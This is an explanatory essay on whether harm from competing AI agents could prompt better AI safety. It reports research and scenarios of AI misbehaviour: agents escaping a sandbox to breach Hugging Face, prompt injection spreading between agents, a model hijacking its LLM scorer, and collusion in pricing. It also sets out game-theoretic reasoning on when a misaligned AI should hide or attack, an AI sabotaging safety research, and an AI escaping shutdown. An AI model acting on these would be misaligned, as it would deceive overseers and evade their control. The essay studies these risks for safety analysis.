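# Could harm from many competing AI agents lead to better AI safety?

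## What the question asks

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Companies, governments and private people run these agents, and agents with different owners have begun to deal with one another directly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, but that some already traded million-dollar assets and others recommended actions to military commanders.

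Agents that meet in this way can do damage that none of their owners wanted. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent accidents and catastrophes from AI, and some people in it see a possible benefit in such damage. If it were bad enough to alarm people but mild enough to recover from, it might push developers and governments to fix the underlying faults before AI systems grow powerful enough to do irreversible harm. Others expect the damage to come too late, or expect people to misread it or get used to it.

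### The terms

A system that compares fares, books the seat, pays for it and puts the trip in the calendar is an agent in the sense above, while a chatbot that only recommends a flight is not. The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?* (2026) uses much the same examples. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers delegating tasks to other agents, which is one way agents come to interact. Hammond and colleagues concede that it is not always clear what makes something an "AI agent" rather than just an "AI system".

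A multipolar world has many AI systems or developers, none of which dominates the rest. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, point to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the idea and define it as a world that no single AI takes over. That definition is broad. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) separates an oligopoly, in which a few distinct AIs compete in a semi-stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. The argument that harm could lead to better safety fits the diluted world better, because even the first clash between a few powerful AIs could be catastrophic.

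Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is a failure to do so. Suppose a customer asks an agent to get a refund for a late parcel, and the agent gets it by reporting that the parcel never came. The agent has completed the task, but the customer didn't intend to lie. If the agent had failed because it couldn't find the refund form, the fault would have been a lack of capability, not misalignment. Misalignment already happens in practice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by leading companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results.

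Containment limits what an AI system can reach or do, whatever its goals. A shopping agent with a £50 prepaid card cannot spend more than £50, even if it is badly misaligned. Developers contain agents during tests by running them in a sandbox, a computing environment that they try to seal off from the internet and live systems. People easily confuse containment with alignment because both make the next accident less likely. But the prepaid card doesn't change the agent's goals, so giving the same agent a company credit card would bring back the danger.

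In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, much as a property manager might rewrite the rules of a block of flats so that the residents can never dismiss him. People who study the evidence disagree about how close this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports only "weak plausibility" for scenarios in which people lose control of general-purpose AI, and cites that as a reason to keep monitoring. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that one incident in July 2026 felt more than halfway to a full takeover.

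A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act against larger risks. An everyday equivalent is a small kitchen fire that could prompt a landlord to rewire the building. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* objects that one person's warning shot is another's easily patched bug, so in practice the term means "an event that will convince me", which is circular. The definition here avoids this by requiring only that the event could prompt action. The kitchen fire counts even if the landlord only repaints the ceiling, so whether a warning shot leads to action is still a question to investigate.

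### Which harm counts

The question concerns harm done by many AI agents, with different owners or different goals, without any joint plan to seize control. In a hypothetical example, several hundred hospitals use purchasing agents from different vendors. When a rumour of a drug shortage spreads, every agent orders six months' stock within the hour, which is what its own hospital wants, and patients elsewhere go without.

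*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines multi-agent risks as hazards that emerge from interaction between agents and may be absent when each agent runs alone. Tests of single agents can therefore miss them. Governments have started to plan for systems whose agents have different owners. For example, the Australian Government's *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries.

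The hospital example also exposes a difficulty for the hopeful argument. As Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning each agent with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. Misaligned agents will cause some of the damage from competition, and that damage is evidence about alignment. But agents that are perfectly aligned with the people who run them will also cause damage, such as the drug shortage. The shortage is evidence about purchasing rules and shared stock, and a sensible official who investigated it might never think about alignment.

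Three similar cases should be kept separate from this one. The first is takeover by a single system, with no rival AIs to fail before it. The second is a coalition of AIs against humans, for which Thane Ruthenis makes a "common-sense case" in a post that Raemon and Dakara list. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a borderline case, because the AIs of three companies only a month apart do compete, but they compete for control itself. The third is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 in which attackers used AI coding agents to exploit weaknesses. People chose those targets, so the breach is more relevant to access and policing than to what agents do when nobody has told them to attack.

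The best-known real event also falls just outside the case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed the dangerous actions, which rules out misuse. But because the agents had one developer and cooperated, the incident is good evidence about how people react to a rogue agent (one acting outside the control or authorisation of the people responsible for it) and much weaker evidence about how rival agents behave.

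### The hopeful argument in six links

Policymakers face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The hopeful argument amounts to a way out of the dilemma, in which the agents' own failures supply the evidence in time. For that to happen, six things have to hold:

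1. Agents exist in number, with different owners or goals, and none dominates.
2. They do damage.
3. The damage stays below catastrophe and comes early enough to leave time for a change of course.
4. People notice it and blame AI.
5. Developers or governments respond.
6. The response improves alignment, and not only something else.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* proposes similar tests. A useful warning shot must be likely and timely, which covers the first three links. It must also be visceral, sudden, unexpected and attributed to AI, which all fall under the fourth. Then it must produce a backlash against AI development, with a workable policy ready. The authors add that AI need not have been responsible, so long as people think it was. That may be true if the aim is to stop development, which they favour. It is less convincing for the sixth link, because engineers who have the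 wrong cause in mind will probably fix the wrong thing. The authors apply their tests to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and leave fully autonomous rogue AI to future work, so their grades do not carry over to competing agents.

A person can find each of the six links quite likely and still have to think it unlikely that all six hold. If each link had an 80% chance of holding once the ones before it had held, the chance that all six hold would be about 26%. At 90% each it would be 53%, and at 70% each, 12%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and anyone can make an argument look weak by splitting it into more steps and giving every step the same 80%.

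Multiplying the chances works only if each one is the chance that a link holds "once the ones before it have held". If someone instead judges each link on its own and gives it 80%, the product can be badly wrong, because the links are not independent. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and each link has a 95% chance of holding in the slow world and a 65% chance in the fast one, independently of the others within each world. Every link still averages 80%, but the whole chain has a 74% chance of holding in the slow world and an 8% chance in the fast one. That averages to about 41%, whereas multiplying six 80% chances gives 26%. Six links at 80% each are compatible with any overall chance from zero (if at least one link always fails, but which one varies) to 80% (if they all hold or fail together).

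Some connections between the links help the hopeful argument. More agents mean more chances of damage, and a public that blames AI is more likely to demand a response. Other connections weaken it, because worse damage is harder to ignore but also more likely to be the catastrophe that the third link rules out. Frequent small accidents make the second link nearly certain but weaken the fourth, since people get used to them.

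More than one incident could also start the chain from harm to better alignment. If each incident had a 10% chance of leading to better alignment, ten independent incidents would give a 65% chance that at least one did. But incidents are not independent, because the first may teach people what to look for in the second or may lead them to dismiss it.

### Where the views part

Optimism about the second and third links comes mainly from the blogger titotal, who argues that waiting would be too risky for AIs with rival goals, so they would fail early and in public. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers it quite plausible that no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, counts it as a major warning shot but doubts that another as clear will come before it is too late. The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects harm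 to build up gradually through competition and people to come to accept it as normal. Hammond and colleagues argue that risks from interaction need their own research and that work on single systems will not necessarily solve them.

Others see less danger. In AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun observed that people have mounted cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that let models attack also help them defend.

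### Attention, regulation and alignment

Much of the disagreement about the last two links comes from confusing three possible results of an incident. Salience is how much attention the public, developers and governments give an issue. Regulation is a set of rules that developers must follow. Progress in alignment is a change in the AI systems themselves that makes them more reliably pursue what people intend.

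CyberScoop reported that after the Hugging Face incident, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for more details and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. This official attention sets no rule for how anyone builds AI. It also may not change anyone's view of the larger danger. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

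Regulation can also happen without progress in alignment. AP noted that in June 2026, before the incident, President Trump had signed an order creating a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Officials could carry out all of these reviews and keep some dangerous models off the market without anyone learning how to train a better-aligned one. A developer's researchers may also find a better training method without any law or press coverage.

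A single company's response can mix these kinds. OpenAI announced stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life and more isolated sandboxes with less internet access, among other measures. The sandboxes are containment. The requirements count towards the sixth link only if models trained under them turn out better aligned, which takes time to establish. Containment may still give alignment research more time, but it may also make that research seem less urgent by removing the visible trouble.

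People who take the same incident seriously can draw different conclusions from it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told AP that the incident was a warning not to make the models any smarter. Zahra Timsah, who runs a company that sells AI governance tools, expected it to increase pressure for rigorous testing and better containment. Neither response would by itself make an AI system better aligned.

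## How agents without a common plan can do damage

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to work together. Conflict, which they define broadly, occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome even though another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when sellers who should compete keep prices high. They also describe seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, selection for bad traits and dynamics that run out of control.

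Competition causes some of the damage, but agents can also do damage just by interacting. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers only groups of agents that a single organisation controls, yet it identifies six ways such groups can fail, including conversations that go round in circles and agents that reinforce one another's mistakes. This complicates the first step of the hopeful argument, because if interaction alone does the damage, one dominant developer's agents could produce the warning without any rivals.

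### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Suppose ten haulage firms each run an agent that looks up freight prices on the same public server. An agent that queries the server constantly gains 3 for its owner through better-timed bookings, but the extra load slows the server, which costs each of the ten firms 1, including the agent's owner.

Constant querying therefore leaves a firm 2 better off than holding back, whatever the other nine do. The firm ends at plus 2 instead of 0 if the others hold back, and at minus 7 instead of minus 9 if they all query constantly. So every agent queries constantly, and each firm gains 3, loses 10 and ends at minus 7, whereas each would have ended at 0 if all ten had held back.

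Constant querying causes losses only in groups of four or more firms. When all *n* firms in a group query constantly, each ends with a net gain of 3 − *n*. Two firms would gain 1 each, three would break even, and four would lose 1 each. A developer who tested the agents in pairs would therefore see only a benefit.

Like the hospitals' purchasing agents, these agents serve their owners faithfully, so none is misaligned in the usual sense. An agent aligned with people in general would hold back, because constant querying gains its owner 3 but does 10 in total harm. But a firm that chose such an agent on its own would drop from minus 7 to minus 9. Either a charge of more than 2 for constant use or an enforceable limit would end the dilemma without any change to the agents.

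Hammond and colleagues give an example that is already close to possible, in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Agents that meet repeatedly can punish one another for greed, which sometimes keeps it in check. Piatti and colleagues tested this in GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots and most current agents) share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models they tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

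In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, Vallinder and Hughes let agents inherit the successful strategies of earlier generations. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated 80–90% of the time throughout. Those on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at about 70% and declined, and those on Google's Gemini were often below 60%. Both studies date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The gap between models is more useful because it means training can affect how a group of agents handles a dilemma, though it can't remove the dilemma.

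### Rivalry, deception and sabotage

Competition can also change the agents themselves. Developers and customers keep the agents that win and drop the ones that lose. If deceit sometimes helps an agent win, the agents that remain will tend to be more deceitful, even though nobody asked for it.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. During training, a model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check new messages for false claims and other harmful content.

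Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The starting rates were often low, so large percentage increases could reflect small absolute ones. False claims in Qwen's social media posts rose by up to 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The share of its sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%. In Llama's social media posts, however, false claims fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in the second variant.

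El and Zou present the harm as a trade-off for competitive success, but sometimes there was hardly any success. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57% under the first training method, yet simulated buyers preferred the trained model to the original only 50.08% of the time. El and Zou's abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the detailed results show that the gain was Llama's and the rise was Qwen's.

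The experiment included one check with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 cases. This supports the claim that training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't test whether people were deceived. The experiment also had no rival owners, since the competing messages in training came from the same model. It is therefore stronger evidence about what happens when developers train a model to win than about what happens when rival agents meet.

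Still, the models had instructions to stay truthful, so their false claims were a case of misalignment, unlike the server overload. An engineer who traced a false advertisement back to this kind of training would learn something useful about how to train models.

Agents may also interfere with one another directly. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how hidden instructions can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale from 0 to 10. When told that another language model would do the scoring, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and got it to return a score of 1,000. It never tried this when told that humans would do the scoring. Nobody had asked the model to use the technique described in the documents. The scorer was acting as a supervisor, and the experiment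 involved no competing agents.

In a trading simulation by Shearer and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues also describe, an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark because of competition. This misled other traders about the state of the market. Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight nations in a diplomacy simulation. All five models they tried escalated in some form, even when the simulation started neutral and peaceful options were available.

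Conflict in the broad sense doesn't require hostility. Suppose a seller's agent may accept anything above £80 and a buyer's agent may pay up to £100, but neither knows the other's limit. If the seller's agent holds out for £95 and the buyer's for £85, there is no sale, and the owners lose £20 of value they could have shared. Hammond and colleagues point out that more capable agents won't necessarily solve this problem, because each side still has a reason to hide its limit.

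### Tacit collusion

Rivals can also harm other people by competing too little. Suppose two shops use agents that reset their prices every morning. One agent cuts its price and wins customers, the other matches it the next day, and both shops earn less. After a few rounds, each agent has evidence that a price cut starts a price war, so both keep their prices high, and the shops profit at their customers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the sellers never communicate.

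Simple pricing programs may already have done damage without a common plan. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language model agents also charged more than the competitive price, without any instruction to collude. An agent tended to follow its competitor's price changes, both up and down. To test whether reasoning about the danger of price wars contributed to the high prices, the experimenters inserted such reasoning into an agent's record and reran the market from that point. Prices were significantly higher. Small changes to the agents' instructions also had a large effect on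 prices.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of similar agents that put a high value on future profits kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents generally weakened this collusion, but a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

A plain instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to about $1.03–$1.05, close to the cost of supplying one more unit. That is below the price at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone in a single round. Sellers have no reason to use the instruction, because they profit from high prices. A regulator would have to require it and then check that sellers had not weakened it elsewhere in the prompt.

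Collusion is also unlikely to serve as a warning shot. Customers who pay a few per cent more don't see an accident, and they may blame inflation or greedy shopkeepers. If an investigator did find the cause, regulators would usually respond with competition law.

### Failed coordination

Agents that want the same thing can still interfere with each other. This happens when several conventions would work, but the agents have learned different ones and have no time to agree on one. For example, drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but they can collide if some keep left and others keep right.

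Hammond and colleagues tested this problem in a driving simulation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same model without the special training. Because the experimenters deliberately taught the copies opposite rules, the result is evidence of how bad a mismatch can be, but not of how often one will occur.

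Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except where agents must decide in a split second or communicating takes too many resources. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because they arise from the agents' goals. So one kind of early accident may become less common as models improve, even if no one has learned how to align them.

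### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, one agent's output changes what a second agent does, and the second agent's response then affects the first. The loop becomes dangerous when each round makes the effect larger. Suppose one bookseller's program always charges 25% more than its rival, and the rival's program always charges 2% less than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.98, or 1.225. A £40 textbook would pass £1 million after 50 rounds. If the first program charged only 1% more, the price would drift down instead.

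In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until they were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. No one had to buy the book, so this did no harm. But similar loops between fast trading programs can do damage before a person has time to react, and such programs contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010.

The most detailed evidence for language-model agents comes from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study that used real email accounts and computers. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, lasting memory and access to a shared chat server, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions.

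One researcher told two of the agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages with thoughts and a further question. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. That is roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was small. The agents also went beyond the request by designing a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux scheduled a task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. In a separate test, when asked to monitor a file, Ash started two programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

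In an earlier incident in the same study, the agents appeared to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. But a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. It is easy to mistake this for a runaway loop when people and agents share a channel.

### Errors and instructions that spread

A mistake spreads when one agent uses another's output and has no independent way to check it. To measure this, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, each time in a different style, such as for teenagers or as humour. After each rewrite, they asked the model factual questions about the original article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite could look acceptable on its own, so a check on any single step might miss most of the loss.

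Bad instructions can spread in the same way. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can treat text in a document as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Shapira and colleagues consider it a structural feature of these systems and doubt that developers can simply fix it.

In one test, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, including by sending Flux an email. When the document listed certain people as banned, Ash removed them from the server. Ash also sent the link to another agent and explained it, without any instruction to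 do so from the researcher or in the document.

Such instructions can spread quickly. In a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, Gu and colleagues simulated up to one million agents and found that a single doctored image could compromise all of them through their ordinary interactions. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to go from one to a million.

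The same openness to one another's messages can also protect agents. A researcher asked both Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira complied and Doug refused. When the two later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. Nobody had told them to discuss the request. In another test, an agent refused to publish a fake system update that contained hidden instructions for other agents.

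Agreement between agents isn't always reassuring. When a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira claiming to be their real owner, locked out by an impostor, both rejected the claim and congratulated each other. Their evidence was a message from the chat account that the email said was stolen. They were right, because the email was a test, but they would probably have rejected the claim even if it had been true.

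*Agents of Chaos* documents at least ten serious security breaches, but almost none of the harm came from competition. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and in the worst cases those people were trying to cause trouble. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Their results are good evidence that agents can pass problems on to one another, but no evidence that agents with rival owners will do so unprompted.

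### Correlated failure

Agents can fail together without communicating. In a correlated failure, many systems fail in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so agents with different names and owners may run on the same model. If that model mishandles a certain kind of input, every agent running on it may make the same mistake when given such an input.

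Correlation can make agents fail at the same time without changing the average amount of damage. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about one fails per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is below one in ten million. If they all share one fault, none fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 100 fail on the other day. The average is one failure a day in both cases, but a company that can cope with one broken agent may not cope with 100.

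Financial markets are the clearest place where this could do harm. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how trading agents with similar models and training data might pick similar investments. When prices fall, their automatic sell orders would trigger together, which would make prices swing more and could cause a crash as they all try to sell the same investments. The survey presents this as a plausible mechanism, not as something that has already happened.

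Sarah Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England gave a similar warning in *Agents of change*, a speech of 30 June. She said that AI agents could amplify market swings during periods of stress if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She thought this especially likely if the agents' objectives drift from their original goals or from those of public policy, and she linked that drift to misalignment. But she said that trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, although this could change quickly. Her most immediate concern about AI and financial stability was cyberattacks.

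Breeden said that the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, using simulations to study which features of agents lead to herding. The work could also explore whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, or kill switches for faulty models. Most of these measures would contain the damage, but she also raised the possibility of changing what agents pursue by building public policy goals into their objectives.

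Agents that act alike don't always destabilise a market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a simulation with a single asset, a market maker who quotes prices, and "noise" traders who trade without regard to the asset's value. As language-model agents replaced the noise traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. This held for all three families of models, even though each run used only one kind of language-model trader. The agents could tell when the price was too high or too low and traded to correct it.

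The outcome is different when the shared information is wrong. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a simulation in which language-model traders read the same misleading commentary and mispriced the asset together, and more capable models acted more alike. It also cites a finding that ten forecasting models were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. These results are compatible with the calmer simulation, because traders who act on the same information will push a price towards its true value if that information is accurate and away from it if it is false.

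All of this evidence comes from simulated markets, and real markets have rules that limit some of the damage. Those rules help only if the people who build trading agents follow them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* rated academic designs for trading agents and found that none included the controls that market rules require.

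## The case that competing agents would fail early and in public

Agents that overload a server or pass on a bad instruction are doing ordinary jobs badly. The blogger titotal considers a more extreme case in which many AIs with different goals each secretly want to take over the world. In the usual story, such an AI behaves well for years while it gathers knowledge and power, and acts only when it can't lose. He objects that it wouldn't have years if rival AIs were plotting too.

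He made the argument in two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and combined it with his other views in *The bullseye framework*. The earlier post is about AIs that attack even though they know they will probably lose. The later one, *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), is about AIs that attack because they wrongly expect to win. titotal calls all this speculation and asks readers not to take his simulations as serious predictions.

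He also doubts his own premise that most advanced AIs would be single-minded maximisers, which pursue a fixed goal whatever the consequences. The earlier post assumes this for the sake of argument, so he claims only that if people who fear such AIs are right about the AIs' goals, the world should see failed attacks first.

### An AI that cannot afford to wait

The standard example of a single-minded maximiser is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn all the matter it could reach, including people, into them. If a second AI's only goal were to make pencils, the two couldn't both have all the matter, so each would threaten the other as much as it threatened humanity.

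Two versions of the same product can also be rivals. If a company is about to replace a system whose goal is to make red paperclips with one whose goal is to make blue ones, the old system will fail at its goal unless it escapes or stops its successor. Software companies release new versions frequently, so titotal expects the number of rivals to grow quickly.

Waiting therefore makes an AI stronger but also adds competitors. A simple formula captures the trade-off:

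chance of final success = *P*(*t*) / *N*(*t*)

Here *P*(*t*) is the chance that the AI defeats humanity if it attacks at time *t*, and *N*(*t*) is the number of AIs competing, including itself. Dividing by *N* assumes that the AIs fight one another after humanity has lost, and that each is equally likely to win. Newcomers may be stronger because they are better built or weaker because they started late, so *N* is an effective number that counts a strong newcomer as more than one AI and a weak newcomer as less than one.

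Suppose *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year, while *N* starts at 1 and grows 1.5-fold. After three years *P* is 8% and *N* is about 3.4, so the AI's chance of final success has risen from 1% to 2.4%. *P* reaches 100% after about 6.6 years, when *N* is nearly 15 and the chance of final success is just under 7%. A year later the chance is down to 4.5%, because *P* can't rise any further but *N* keeps growing. The AI therefore does best to hide for 6.6 years and then launch an attack that is certain to defeat humanity, which gets no warning.

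With the growth rates swapped, *P* grows 1.5-fold a year and *N* doubles, so the chance of final success falls by a quarter each year, from 1% to 0.75% and then to 0.56%. The AI's best option is to attack at once, even though the attack has a 99% chance of failing. An AI that started at 0.001% would make the same choice, because a lower start shrinks all its later chances in the same proportion. titotal calls this the kamikaze scenario and expects it to produce a continuous stream of doomed attacks.

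Even an AI that benefits from waiting may act early. Suppose the fast-growing AI in the first example had a second plan that would be ready after three years but could never have more than a 50% chance of defeating humanity. Its overall chance of success would be about 15%, more than twice that of the perfect plan. If the AI attacked this way, people would have an even chance of surviving to learn from it, which is better than no chance but still a terrible way to get a warning.

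The model's prediction depends on whether an AI's ability to take over grows faster than the competition. titotal thinks the competition will grow faster, because he considers world takeover very hard and expects early AIs to be flawed. He admits this is probably a minority view among people concerned with AI safety. His argument also depends on there being many competitors, because if only a few companies could afford to build such systems, *N* would hardly grow and the AI would wait.

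The hopeful argument also depends on the early attacks failing. If each had a 1% chance of success and nothing changed between attacks, the chance that at least one succeeded would pass 50% at the 69th attempt. If people learned enough from every failure to halve the next attack's chance of success, the total risk from an endless series would be only about 2%. titotal suggests that the starting chance might be far below 1%, or that security might improve after a few failures. But that improvement is part of what the hopeful argument is trying to establish.

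The formula assigns no value to an AI keeping quiet. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* presents a scenario in which a misaligned AI in March 2028 is in almost the position titotal describes. It can't take over and should expect stronger successors to replace it. Yet instead of attacking, it mostly does the work its developers ask for and sometimes subtly sabotages safety research. It finds several security holes, but none offers a good enough chance of success to justify the risk of getting caught. Because there has been no major incident, calls for a slowdown don't persuade the company or the government. That December, the company deploys a more capable misaligned AI, which eventually takes over.

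An AI might keep quiet like this in the hope that a successor will share its goals. Suppose an immediate attack has a 0.1% chance of success. If the AI thinks a successor has a 5% chance of taking over, and a 10% chance of sharing its goals if it does, then waiting gives those goals a 0.5% chance of prevailing, so the AI should wait.

Redwood Research thinks such hopes are often weak, because two misaligned AIs are unlikely to share goals if those goals come from a wide range. It proposes that developers offer the early AI a deal, such as money for a foundation that represents its interests, in exchange for help that includes demonstrating its misalignment. If that worked, people would be warned without an attack having to happen. Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle is that the AI would have to trust the developers to pay.

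titotal's own view of what AIs will want also weakens his model. In *The bullseye framework* he argues that training is unlikely to produce single-minded maximisers. An AI with flexible goals doesn't care if its developers rewrite them, whereas a maximiser has to rebel, and developers delete systems that rebel. If he is right, the desperate attackers mostly won't exist. That would be good news, but it would also remove this source of warnings.

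### Why rivals might not wait together

AIs that fear one another could instead join forces. If they pooled what they knew, *P* could grow faster than *N* for the whole group, and they would be back in the case where it pays to wait. titotal considers this probably the worst outcome for humanity, because a secret coalition would be harder to beat than one AI. But he expects such alliances to break down. He illustrates the problem with two AIs, A and B, that must each choose whether to strike the other first or wait and grow:

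| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 20 : 20 | 51 : 10 |
| **A waits** | 10 : 51 | 50 : 50 |

The numbers are each AI's percentage chance of eventually winning, with A's first. If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. A does better by attacking in both cases, and so does B, so both attack and get 20 when they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known kind of social dilemma, and it helps humanity because the chance that neither AI wins is 60% if both attack, compared with zero if both wait.

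The dilemma depends on one percentage point. If the 51 were 49, an AI that expects the other to wait would do better by waiting too. A fight would still be possible, because an AI that expects an attack should strike first. With these numbers, A should attack if it thinks there is more than a 1-in-11 chance that B will.

Against people who expect AIs to cooperate, titotal argues that even if 90% of AIs were perfectly rational, the other 10% could undermine the trust that agreements need. In the revised game, a 10% chance of meeting a reckless partner is just enough to make A attack. But if a surprise attack were worth 40 instead of 49, A would wait unless it thought B was more likely than not to attack. So a few reckless AIs can wreck an alliance only if the others stand to gain a lot or lose very little by striking first.

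People often solve such dilemmas with a third party, such as a court, that punishes whoever breaks an agreement. titotal points out that the only third party strong enough to police these AIs would be another AI that wanted both of them gone. He also expects that a slow-growing AI would strike before its partner got too far ahead, and that an AI whose goal required living humans would sabotage any plan to kill them. An AI that wanted to seem trustworthy could report its rivals to people. If defeating humanity would give the winner enough power to destroy every other AI, the others would help people stop whichever AI came closest to winning.

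However, competing AIs could also divide what they want instead of fighting over it. Redwood Research draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who gave three reasons why rational parties might fight even when a deal would be better for both. They may hide what they know, want something they can't divide, or be unable to trust each other's promises. An AI that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make pencils could easily divide matter between them. If AIs could also prove their intentions to one another better than people can, they might have little reason to fight.

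The AI Futures Project describes such a deal in its scenario about competing companies. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI, suspects that its developers will shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The leading Chinese AI then agrees to merge with it, and hundreds of thousands of copies of both combine into one entity so that neither can betray the other. The threat of shutdown should make Agent-4 desperate, but it responds by secretly escaping and forming an alliance. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a deal is, and a merger between two AIs would be easier to arrange than one between thousands.

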